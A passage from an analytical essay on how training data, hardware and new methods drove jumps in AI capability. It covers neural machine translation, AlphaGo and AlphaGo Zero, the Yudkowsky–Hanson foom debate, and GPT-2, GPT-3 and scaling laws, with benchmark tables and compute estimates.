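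A year later, neural systems did much better. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) report in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* that Edinburgh's neural system ranked first alone in four of the twelve directions, those to and from Czech and German, and tied for first in three more. From German to English, it scored 0.82 and the next system scored 0.25. These scores show only how far apart that year's systems were, so they don't measure progress since 2015.

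Older methods still ranked highest for some languages. A rule-based program, built from hand-written grammar and dictionaries, ranked first for English-to-Russian translation in both years. Online statistical systems took the top places for Turkish, which had less training text. This fits Koehn and Knowles's finding that neural translation does worse when data is scarce.

None of this converts easily into years of progress. WMT uses new test sentences every year, so no single test has a series of earlier phrase-based scores that could show a trend. BLEU can also mislead when it is used to compare different kinds of systems. Bojar and colleagues found that rule-based systems got much lower BLEU scores than human judgments would suggest.

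Scores on the 2014 English–French test show how the neural method improved. A later system with a way of handling rare words reached 37.5, just above the phrase-based 37.0. Deep-Att, a deeper network with attention, got 40.4, and Google's system got 41.2 in 2016. Each of these neural scores came from several networks combined. The improvement took about two years and several inventions, whereas AlexNet's lead appeared in a single contest.

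### Google's system

Google announced its neural translation system in September 2016, and other translation companies soon adopted the method. The system's encoder and decoder each had eight layers. Wu and colleagues found that simply stacking LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six, and very poorly beyond eight. They solved this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that corrections pass through the network more easily. Image recognition researchers had used the same idea the year before.

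Training a basic English–French model on the WMT text took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80s, graphics chips for data centres. That is about 576 chip-days, compared with 10 to 12 for a single AlexNet network, and each K80 was also faster than a 2012 gaming card. Models for the public service trained for even more steps, and they did not need dropout because they learned from Google's private collections.

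Running the trained system also took a lot of computation. Translating about 6,000 sentences took 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors, 3,028 on a graphics chip, and 384 on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google had designed for neural networks and used to run the public service. Part of the hardware therefore came from investment in AI, not from spare capacity in another industry.

Google reported that the new system made 60 percent fewer errors than its phrase-based one. It based this figure on people's ratings of translations of 500 sentences in each direction, on a scale from 0 to 6 (perfect). The raters also scored human translations of the same sentences.

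| Direction | Google's error reduction | Human | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 5.50 | 5.43 | 4.89 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 5.37 | 5.19 | 4.87 |
| English to French | 64% | 5.50 | 5.30 | 4.93 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.05 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.99 | 4.59 | 4.04 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 4.64 | 4.26 | 3.69 |

The percentages are not counts of mistakes. They match the share of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translators that the neural system closed:

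error reduction = (neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

For Chinese to English, the reduction is 0.57 / 0.95, or 60 percent. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the same ratings give a reduction of 25 percent, and the best result in the table falls from 87 to 49 percent. The neural system was clearly better in every direction, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on what counts as an error.

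The same choice affects the claim that the system came close to human quality. Wu and colleagues point out that the sentences were fairly simple and came without their surrounding text, and that the raters did not always fully understand them. Human translations scored only about 5 out of 6, which suggests that the ratings were imprecise or the translators were inconsistent. The team left difficult cases and longer passages for later work.

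Koehn and Knowles tested a different neural system, but their results are another reason to doubt that good ratings on single news and Wikipedia sentences carry over to other material. Their neural system did worse than the phrase-based one on sentences of 60 or more units. It also did poorly on unfamiliar subjects. After training on medical text, it scored 3.9 on legal text, while the phrase-based system scored 10.2. After training on translations of the Koran, it translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

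## Game records, computing power and AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go, four games to one. DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, had trained it partly on records of games people had played online. Other researchers already used such records, much as they used translated documents. AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than earlier Go programs, and DeepMind published unusually detailed figures on how much the hardware helped.

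### Go programs before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, against 10¹²³ for chess. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula, but nobody had found a good enough formula for Go. According to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, a Go player's retrospective, Go programs stayed at about beginner level for decades.

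Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom and others introduced in 2006, does not need a formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It then simulates more games with the moves that are doing well.

Amateur Go ranks run through the kyu grades up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate dan scale that starts at a much higher level. Programs can also have Elo ratings, in which only the differences matter:

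P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, rated the leading programs by playing them against each other. A lead of 230 rating points means winning about 79 percent of games, and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan rank. The ranks below are the highest each program had reached on KGS, a website where people and programs play Go.

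| Program | Method | KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | Search methods from before 2006 | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Pachi | Monte Carlo tree search | 2 dan | 1298 |
| Zen | Monte Carlo tree search | 6 dan | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | Monte Carlo tree search | 6 dan | 1929 |

The yearly record is patchier. Programs also competed on a server called CGOS, and *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress there from 2006 to 2012. The server was then offline until 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes a warning from the programmer David Fotland that ranks from before programs played on KGS are poor evidence, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

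Forecasts of when a program would beat a top Go professional varied more than later news coverage implied. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, suggested in *Wired* in 2014 that it might take another ten years. But Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from the day before the Lee Sedol match, collects some shorter estimates. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, estimated in 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted 2015, slightly earlier than AlphaGo achieved it.

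### Game records and move prediction

The online Go server KGS keeps records of the games people play on it. DeepMind took 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, which gave 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move a strong player chose. The players had produced these examples without pay, and the recorded moves served as labels, whereas the photographs in ImageNet had to be labeled separately.

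Programs had learned from expert games for years. Crazy Stone used them to estimate which small patterns of stones make a move likely. Ilya Sutskever, later one of AlexNet's designers, co-wrote a paper in 2008 on imitating Go experts with convolutional networks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that Go suits these networks well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board, captures depend on neighbouring points, and a position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected.

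According to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh had independently trained deeper networks to predict expert moves by early 2015. These networks could choose reasonable moves without search, though an early one from DeepMind won only 11 percent of its games against Pachi.

### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind first trained a policy network, which takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. It had 13 layers and learned to predict the human moves in the KGS records. The best version picked the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best network from another group. A much simpler policy picked the expert's move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it took 2 millionths of a second per move, compared with 3 thousandths for the network. AlphaGo used this fast policy to play its simulated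 games.

In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

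The third stage needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The human game records were not enough to train it. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share a single result, so 160,000 games supply only 160,000 results. A network trained on them memorised the outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had its policy networks play another 30 million games and took one position from each. This made the errors on training and new games almost equal, at about 0.23.

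During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. At every step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At first, the bonus *u* is four times as large for the likelier move. After seven visits to that move, its *P*/(1 + *N*) has dropped to 0.4/8, or 0.05, below the untried move's 0.1. The search therefore starts with plausible moves but can later try others.

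When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. It then played the move it had visited most often in the search. The original policy network, trained on human games, worked better in this search than the stronger self-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, so the game records had some use beyond giving training a head start.

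DeepMind used 50 GPUs to train the first policy network for three weeks, improve it through self-play for a day, and train the value network for a week. This adds up to 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the computation used to play the 30 million games. Training one AlexNet network took less than a hundredth as many GPU-days.

### How much of the jump was hardware?

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. He played against the distributed version of AlphaGo, which used 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 GPUs. The single-machine version, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. One of these, Crazy Stone, ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs.

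Miles Brundage argued that such comparisons mix up several factors. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), he had proposed tracking several "states of the art" for one task, depending on how much hardware, data and human effort went into a program. A small team with one computer and a large company with a cluster would then have separate trends. The paper also cites a study by Katja Grace, which found that in several fields better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware.

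DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different machines make it possible to roughly separate the two. The 1,498-point gap between GnuGo and Crazy Stone, spread over the nine years from 2006 to 2015, gives a trend of about 166 points a year. The last column shows AlphaGo's lead divided by that rate.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | 252 | 1.5 |
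| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 809 | 4.9 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 961 | 5.8 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1,211 | 7.3 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 1,239 | 7.4 |

Brundage points to the one-GPU version of AlphaGo, which was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. He concludes that it isn't clear how much stronger AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equal hardware. But the one-GPU version may be a poor basis for that comparison, because adding a second GPU gained 557 points, while going from 8 GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, gained only 250. Perhaps one GPU was too slow to run two large networks at once. With two GPUs, the number Krizhevsky used for AlexNet, AlphaGo was more than three amateur dan stronger than Crazy Stone.

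Tests with parts of the program removed support the same conclusion. On the 48-CPU machine, AlphaGo had a rating of 1457 with neither network, well below Crazy Stone. Its rating rose to 2416 with the policy network alone and 2890 with both networks. The networks needed GPUs, but the older programs had no use for them, so much of the apparent gain from hardware depended on having the new method.

So AlphaGo is still above the earlier trend after adjusting for hardware, probably by several years. This estimate is rough because GnuGo is only a stand-in for the best program of 2006, and the trend includes the move from one CPU to 32. The time limits also differed: AlphaGo had 2 seconds per move in the hardware tests, while Crazy Stone had 5 seconds in the tournament.

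Go programs had improved more slowly in the years before 2015, which would make AlphaGo's jump larger when measured in years of earlier progress, but progress picked up again just before DeepMind announced its result. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly by adding neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3, the work of one or two people, gained two or three dan in a few months to reach 5 dan. Deep learning had already begun to improve other programs, and AlphaGo took it much further.

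Effort explains some of the difference. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo, more than on any earlier Go program Brundage knew of, and some of them were experts in computer Go. About a year earlier, game AI researchers at a gathering had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress. If so, progress had been held back partly by the lack of an organisation willing to put that much effort into a board game, which fits the budget account better than an overhang.

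Brundage also thinks that if someone had tried the same method ten or twenty years earlier, the hardware would probably have been too slow for a superhuman program. If they had tried it ten or twenty years later, he thinks the same program might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in a single step. That second scenario is a good example of a hardware overhang, but it did not happen, because DeepMind tried the method when a few hundred GPUs were only just enough to beat a professional.

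### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind kept improving the program after the match with Fan. In January 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, and that May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. AlphaGo Zero followed in October. It learned from the rules alone, starting with random moves, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

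| Version | Playing hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

TPUs are the Google chips that also ran its translation service. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which gives both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. The search no longer plays fast games to the end. In self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and the search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

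(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first part is small when the network's estimate *v* is close to the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is small when the network's probabilities *p* are close to π, the proportions in which the search visited each move. A further small term discourages very large parameters. The network learns to choose immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. A better network also makes the search stronger, so the next games provide better examples.

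AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on the KGS records. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves. But the self-taught program defeated it within the first 24 hours of training, so by 2017 the human records saved DeepMind at most a day.

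The head start from the human games was worth only a day because so many machines were working at once. Updating the network's parameters took 64 GPUs. McAllester's *AlphaZero Results* (2020) estimates that the self-play games took about eight years of thinking time, so the equivalent of about a thousand players had to run side by side for three days. By the same estimate, the head start was worth up to 2.7 years on one machine, so the human games would have been much more valuable to someone with little hardware.

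DeepMind bought this computing power or got it from Google for the purpose; nobody had it left over from other work. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between those two systems. Others later built similar programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo.

New methods mattered too. DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Residual connections, which Google's translation system also used, added over 600 Elo points, and using one network instead of two added about 600 more. Because the data was the same each time, these gains probably came from the design, but the games came from a fully trained AlphaGo Zero and so had already required the large training run.

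### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero revived a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a rapid rise in which one AI system's abilities overtake those of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from October 2017, argues that the program is evidence for his side.

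As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had expected a system's basic design to matter less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go, and a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple system. Yudkowsky also stressed that in only two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program needing to redesign itself. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

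Hanson replied that the question was how one system's abilities would grow across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple tools that outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He thought software that does many different things well usually combines many tools in complicated ways, so the success of one simple program at one game is little evidence of how quickly such software will improve.

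Hanson seems right that Go can't settle how fast a general system would improve. Go suits self-play because a program can generate unlimited games and the rules determine who won. But AlphaGo Zero is more than an additional tool in one respect, because its simpler design replaced parts that programmers had built by hand, and the resulting program was stronger.

The speed is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it first appears. MIRI's newsletter (2017) summarised the announcement as superhuman play within three days "using 4 TPUs", and Yudkowsky also opened with both figures. However, the finished program used the 4 TPUs to play a match. Training took three days because DeepMind ran so many games in parallel, and a laboratory with one 4-TPU machine would have needed years to get the same result.

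## Web text, GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2018 to 2020

Programs that write ordinary language have had to learn from text that people wrote. They can't learn it from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, because language has no rules that decide who has won. By 2018 the web held far more such text than any neural language model had used. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), both from the American AI company OpenAI, learned from web text and then did tasks nobody had specifically trained them for.

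### What was on the web

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007, copies web pages automatically and lets anyone download the results. *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014) used its crawls from 2012 and 2013, which covered about 8 billion pages and contained more than 35 terabytes of text. Two-thirds of the text was English, but even Finnish, at 0.14 percent, came to about 48 gigabytes.

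Much of this text was repeated. The line "Add to" occurred 1.4 billion times and "Unblock User" 712 million times. Buck and colleagues kept one copy of each line, which removed about 80 percent of the English text. The remaining 976 billion tokens were still about 800 times the amount of English in WMT's 2015 French–English training text.

Other sources were smaller but cleaner. Wikipedia provided about 3 billion tokens for GPT-3, and two collections of digitised books provided 67 billion. Reddit users post links and vote on them, and their votes helped identify pages that readers thought worthwhile. People had written and sorted all this material for other readers. Unlike ImageNet's photographs, it needed no labels, because the model was trained to predict the next word, which the text already contains.

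### Counting words at web scale

Google had used text on this scale well before GPT-2. In 2005 its researcher Franz Och showed a conference audience how a translation program improved as its language model learned from more text, ending with over a trillion words and over a thousand processor cores. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the audience's shock, as one author remembered it. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reported training on up to 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 later processed.

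These were n-gram models, where an n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. They get their probabilities by counting:

P(next word | previous words) = count(previous words, then next word) / count(previous words)

If "the red" occurs 10,000 times and "the red house" 300 times, "house" has a probability of 0.03 after "the red". A run that never occurs in the data gets a probability of zero, even if it is good English. The program therefore backs off by dropping the earliest word and looking up the shorter run. In the simplest version described in the team's patent application, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2008), it multiplies the shorter run's frequency by a fixed penalty. The Google team called its method, which takes little computation, Stupid Backoff, and found that its quality approached that of a more careful method as the amount of text grew.

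More text improved machine translation, but each equal gain in BLEU required twice as much data, as Saphra and colleagues point out. Buck and colleagues measured this by adding a Common Crawl language model to an English–Spanish translation system.

| Lines of web text added | BLEU, 2012 test | BLEU, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 200 million | 36.6 | 31.8 |
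| 800 million | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 37.7 | 32.0 |

Four doublings of the web text, from 50 million to 800 million lines, gained 1.0 point on one test and 0.3 on the other. Koehn and Knowles's phrase-based system had gained 3.7 points from four doublings of translated text, though on different material. The web gains may be slightly too high, since some test sentences could have appeared in the crawl.

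One reason is that most long runs of words are rare. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word runs, and 2 trillion tokens can include only a tiny fraction of them. Buck and colleagues' English data contained 264 billion different five-token runs, and each appeared fewer than four times on average. Like a phrase table, an n-gram model stores similar runs as separate entries, so extra text mainly makes the table longer. The full English model took 5.6 terabytes of storage.

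The models also used very little context. A five-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, so it can't use a name from the start of a paragraph. The translation program used the models only to help choose between possible wordings, which would have revealed little of anything a model might have learned about history or arithmetic.

Web text had been used before GPT-2. Saphra and colleagues say that Google's models exploited hardware advances that translation researchers had overlooked, and quickly pushed that hardware to its limits. In 2014 another method, GloVe, used all of Common Crawl to learn a list of numbers for each word. Like translated documents, web text was an overhang in the looser sense that existing methods could learn only a small part of what it contained.

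### Next-token prediction and the Transformer

Like neural translation models, GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict each token from the ones before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these predicted probabilities. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log P(correct next token). Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

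Predicting the next word can teach a model many tasks because people demonstrate them in ordinary writing. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues found web pages that quoted a French sentence such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and added the English in brackets. A model that can translate will predict the words in the brackets better. The same goes for questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries.

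Neural networks had predicted words for years and had already helped in translation. They could treat similar words in similar ways, which n-gram tables could not. But recurrent networks were slow to train on long texts because they had to finish processing one word before starting the next, which left much of the capacity of a graphics chip with thousands of execution units unused.

The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 for translation, removes this chain of steps. It relies on attention, the method that Bahdanau's group had added to recurrent translators. Each layer calculates three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, a GPT model compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones:

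weight of token *j* = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / (sum of exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*) over all tokens *m* up to *i*)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. Token *i* then takes in the average of the values, using these weights. In "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the position of "it" can draw directly on "trophy", however many words lie between them. A small ordinary network then processes each token's list, and the next layer repeats the procedure. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each makes 96 different sets of comparisons.

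Within a layer, no token's calculation depends on another token's result from that same layer. The whole text is already known during training, so the program can calculate the predictions for all 1,024 positions in one of GPT-2's training texts together, as a few very large multiplications, which graphics chips do best. When the model writes new text, it still has to produce one token at a time.

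The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could take in, needs about 2 million comparisons in each set. But the comparisons made up less than 10 percent of the total computation for models of this kind, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

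### GPT-2 and WebText

OpenAI trained its first GPT model, with 117 million parameters, in 2018. After pretraining, the model still had to be fine-tuned on labelled examples for each task. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted to see what a larger model could do without fine-tuning, so they needed text that covered as many subjects as possible.

Most earlier neural language models had learned from a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Common Crawl was the obvious alternative, but in early experiments the team found that many of its pages made little sense. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so the team collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, a score based on readers' votes. This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some poor material, they had just over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes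 of text, which they named WebText.

This solution took little extra work, because Reddit's users had already done the sorting. The paper credits everyone who wrote the text, shared the links and voted for them, and estimates that they numbered many millions.

OpenAI trained four models, the largest of which, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version, citing concerns about misuse. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language modelling tests. It did much worse on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the sentences are in random order and the ability to use long passages is no advantage.

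GPT-2's other results were mixed. It answered questions about a passage as well as three of four systems trained for that test, but often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random. It answered 4.1 percent of general knowledge questions correctly. Radford and colleagues had filtered out foreign-language pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, yet the model scored 11.5 BLEU translating French to English.

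All four models were still improving when training stopped, and the largest did about as well on new web pages as on those it had trained on. The team wrote that it still underfit WebText. AlexNet had nearly the opposite problem, with too few labels for its 60 million parameters. GPT-2 could have learned more from its 40 gigabytes of text, and far more text was available.

### GPT-3's text, compute and cost

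GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and nearly the same design. Most of its training text came from 41 monthly Common Crawl collections made between 2016 and 2019. Brown and colleagues kept pages that resembled text they considered good and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They then added an enlarged version of WebText, two book collections and English Wikipedia.

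| Source | Times seen in training | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team considered WebText2 and Wikipedia better than the other sources, so training went through each about three times. It used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, so a shortage of text did not limit GPT-3's size.

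The rule for training compute gives:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, a figure based on the exact number of parameters, which is slightly below the rounded 175 billion. This is nearly 800,000 times the estimate for training one AlexNet network. A chip performing a trillion operations per second would need about 10,000 years to train GPT-3.

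OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100s, data-centre graphics chips, in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost at around $5 million in 2020 dollars. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of $4.4 million, assuming that one V100 sustains 30 trillion operations per second, and so would need about 330 years for the training run, and that it costs $1.50 an hour. This estimate excludes salaries, failed attempts and smaller test models.

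This was a great deal of money for a language model. After training, the team discovered that a bug had left some test material in the data, but they could not afford to train the model again. DeepMind, however, had already used a comparable amount of computing on a board game in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that GPT-3 took only about twice as much training compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

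### How far results jumped

LAMBADA is the best test for comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The model must predict the last word of a passage, and the test uses only passages in which people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word correctly. Several large models came between GPT-2 and GPT-3, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

| Model | Date | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
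|---|---|---|---|
| Best before GPT-2 | 2018 | | 59.2% |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 63.2% |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8 billion | 66.5% |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | 68.0% |
| GPT-3, no examples | May 2020 | 175 billion | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples | May 2020 | 175 billion | 86.4% |

The record rose by 4.8 points in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. GPT-3 added 8.2 points in about three months without seeing any worked examples. That gain would have taken 1.7 years at the earlier rate, so GPT-3 was about a year and a half ahead of the trend. Its higher score gives a lead of about 3.6 years. As with AlexNet, the trend covers just one year, so these figures are only a guide.

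The higher score comes from few-shot prompting, in which the user puts some solved examples before the question without changing the model's parameters. On LAMBADA, the examples show that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, information an ordinary language model otherwise lacks. A version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG when given such examples, so part of the 18-point gain came from the prompt format. Size mattered too, since the same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised the largest model's by 10.

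Roughly three-fifths of GPT-3's gain over Turing-NLG looks like the ordinary effect of making a model ten times as large. Turing-NLG was roughly twice the size of Megatron-LM and scored 1.5 points higher. Going from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion takes about 3.4 doublings, which at that rate would bring the score to about 73 percent. GPT-3 scored about 3 points more than that without examples in its prompt. Different training text could account for some of the difference, and two earlier models are too few to establish a reliable trend.

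T5 is more relevant to the question of data and compute. It was trained on a trillion tokens from Common Crawl, over three times as many as GPT-3. Its training took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and GPT-3's took nine to ten times as much. T5 needed fine-tuning for each task. After fine-tuning, it answered 50.1 percent of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA correctly, or 60.5 percent with an additional training method. GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples in its prompt and 71.2 percent with some.

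Other tasks also show large gains over GPT-2, but GPT-3 often remained behind systems built for the purpose.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | about 90 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

Leaked test material probably explains little of GPT-3's performance on LAMBADA. About 43 percent of the test passages shared a run of words with the model's training text, but the model scored 86.0 percent on the rest, almost the same as on the whole test.

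*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarizes a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Their surprise fits the overhang model better than the history does. GPT-2 is the better example of an overhang, because a small filter and a recent design got a good deal out of text that anyone could download. With GPT-3, the text and the method were already known, and the main change was that OpenAI paid for a far larger model.

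### The scaling laws and the decision to spend

In early 2020 it was not obvious that spending more on hardware and data would work. Doubling Megatron-LM's size had gained 1.5 points, and one group of researchers cited this to argue that adding orders of magnitude more of both was not the way forward. Branwen had also thought the benefits of scale were starting to fade.

OpenAI had evidence for the opposite view. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published experiments on many smaller language models. They found that the loss fell along a power law as parameters, data or compute increased, provided the other two did not hold the model back. A power law means that each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same amount. Brown and colleagues later fitted one to the models in their own paper:

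loss ≈ 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

*C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.73, or a perplexity of 5.7 per token. Ten times as much compute would lower the loss by about 10 percent, to 1.55, and the perplexity to 4.7.

These are modest returns for ten times the money, and on a graph with linear axes the curve appears to flatten. But a developer could measure the trend on cheap models and use it to estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan's group had found the pattern at smaller scales, and GPT-3 followed it for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The loss therefore fell without a jump as compute grew, and results improved suddenly over time because OpenAI increased compute so quickly.

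The scaling laws did not predict which abilities a lower loss would bring. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that learning from examples in the prompt would improve with size, and built GPT-3 partly to find out. The missing piece had therefore been a combination of belief in scale and the budget to test it. The scaling laws made that belief easier to defend, because they gave someone proposing a $5 million language model much more evidence to show a funder.

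### Using up the text

Kaplan's results also favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that about 20 tokens per parameter made better use of a given amount of compute. By that rule, GPT-3's training compute would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, twice as much text as OpenAI had prepared.

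Developers then began to use much more of the stock. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. Qwen3's total is 120 times GPT-3's, an average increase of 2.6 times a year. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their totals, so these openly available models are the best guide.

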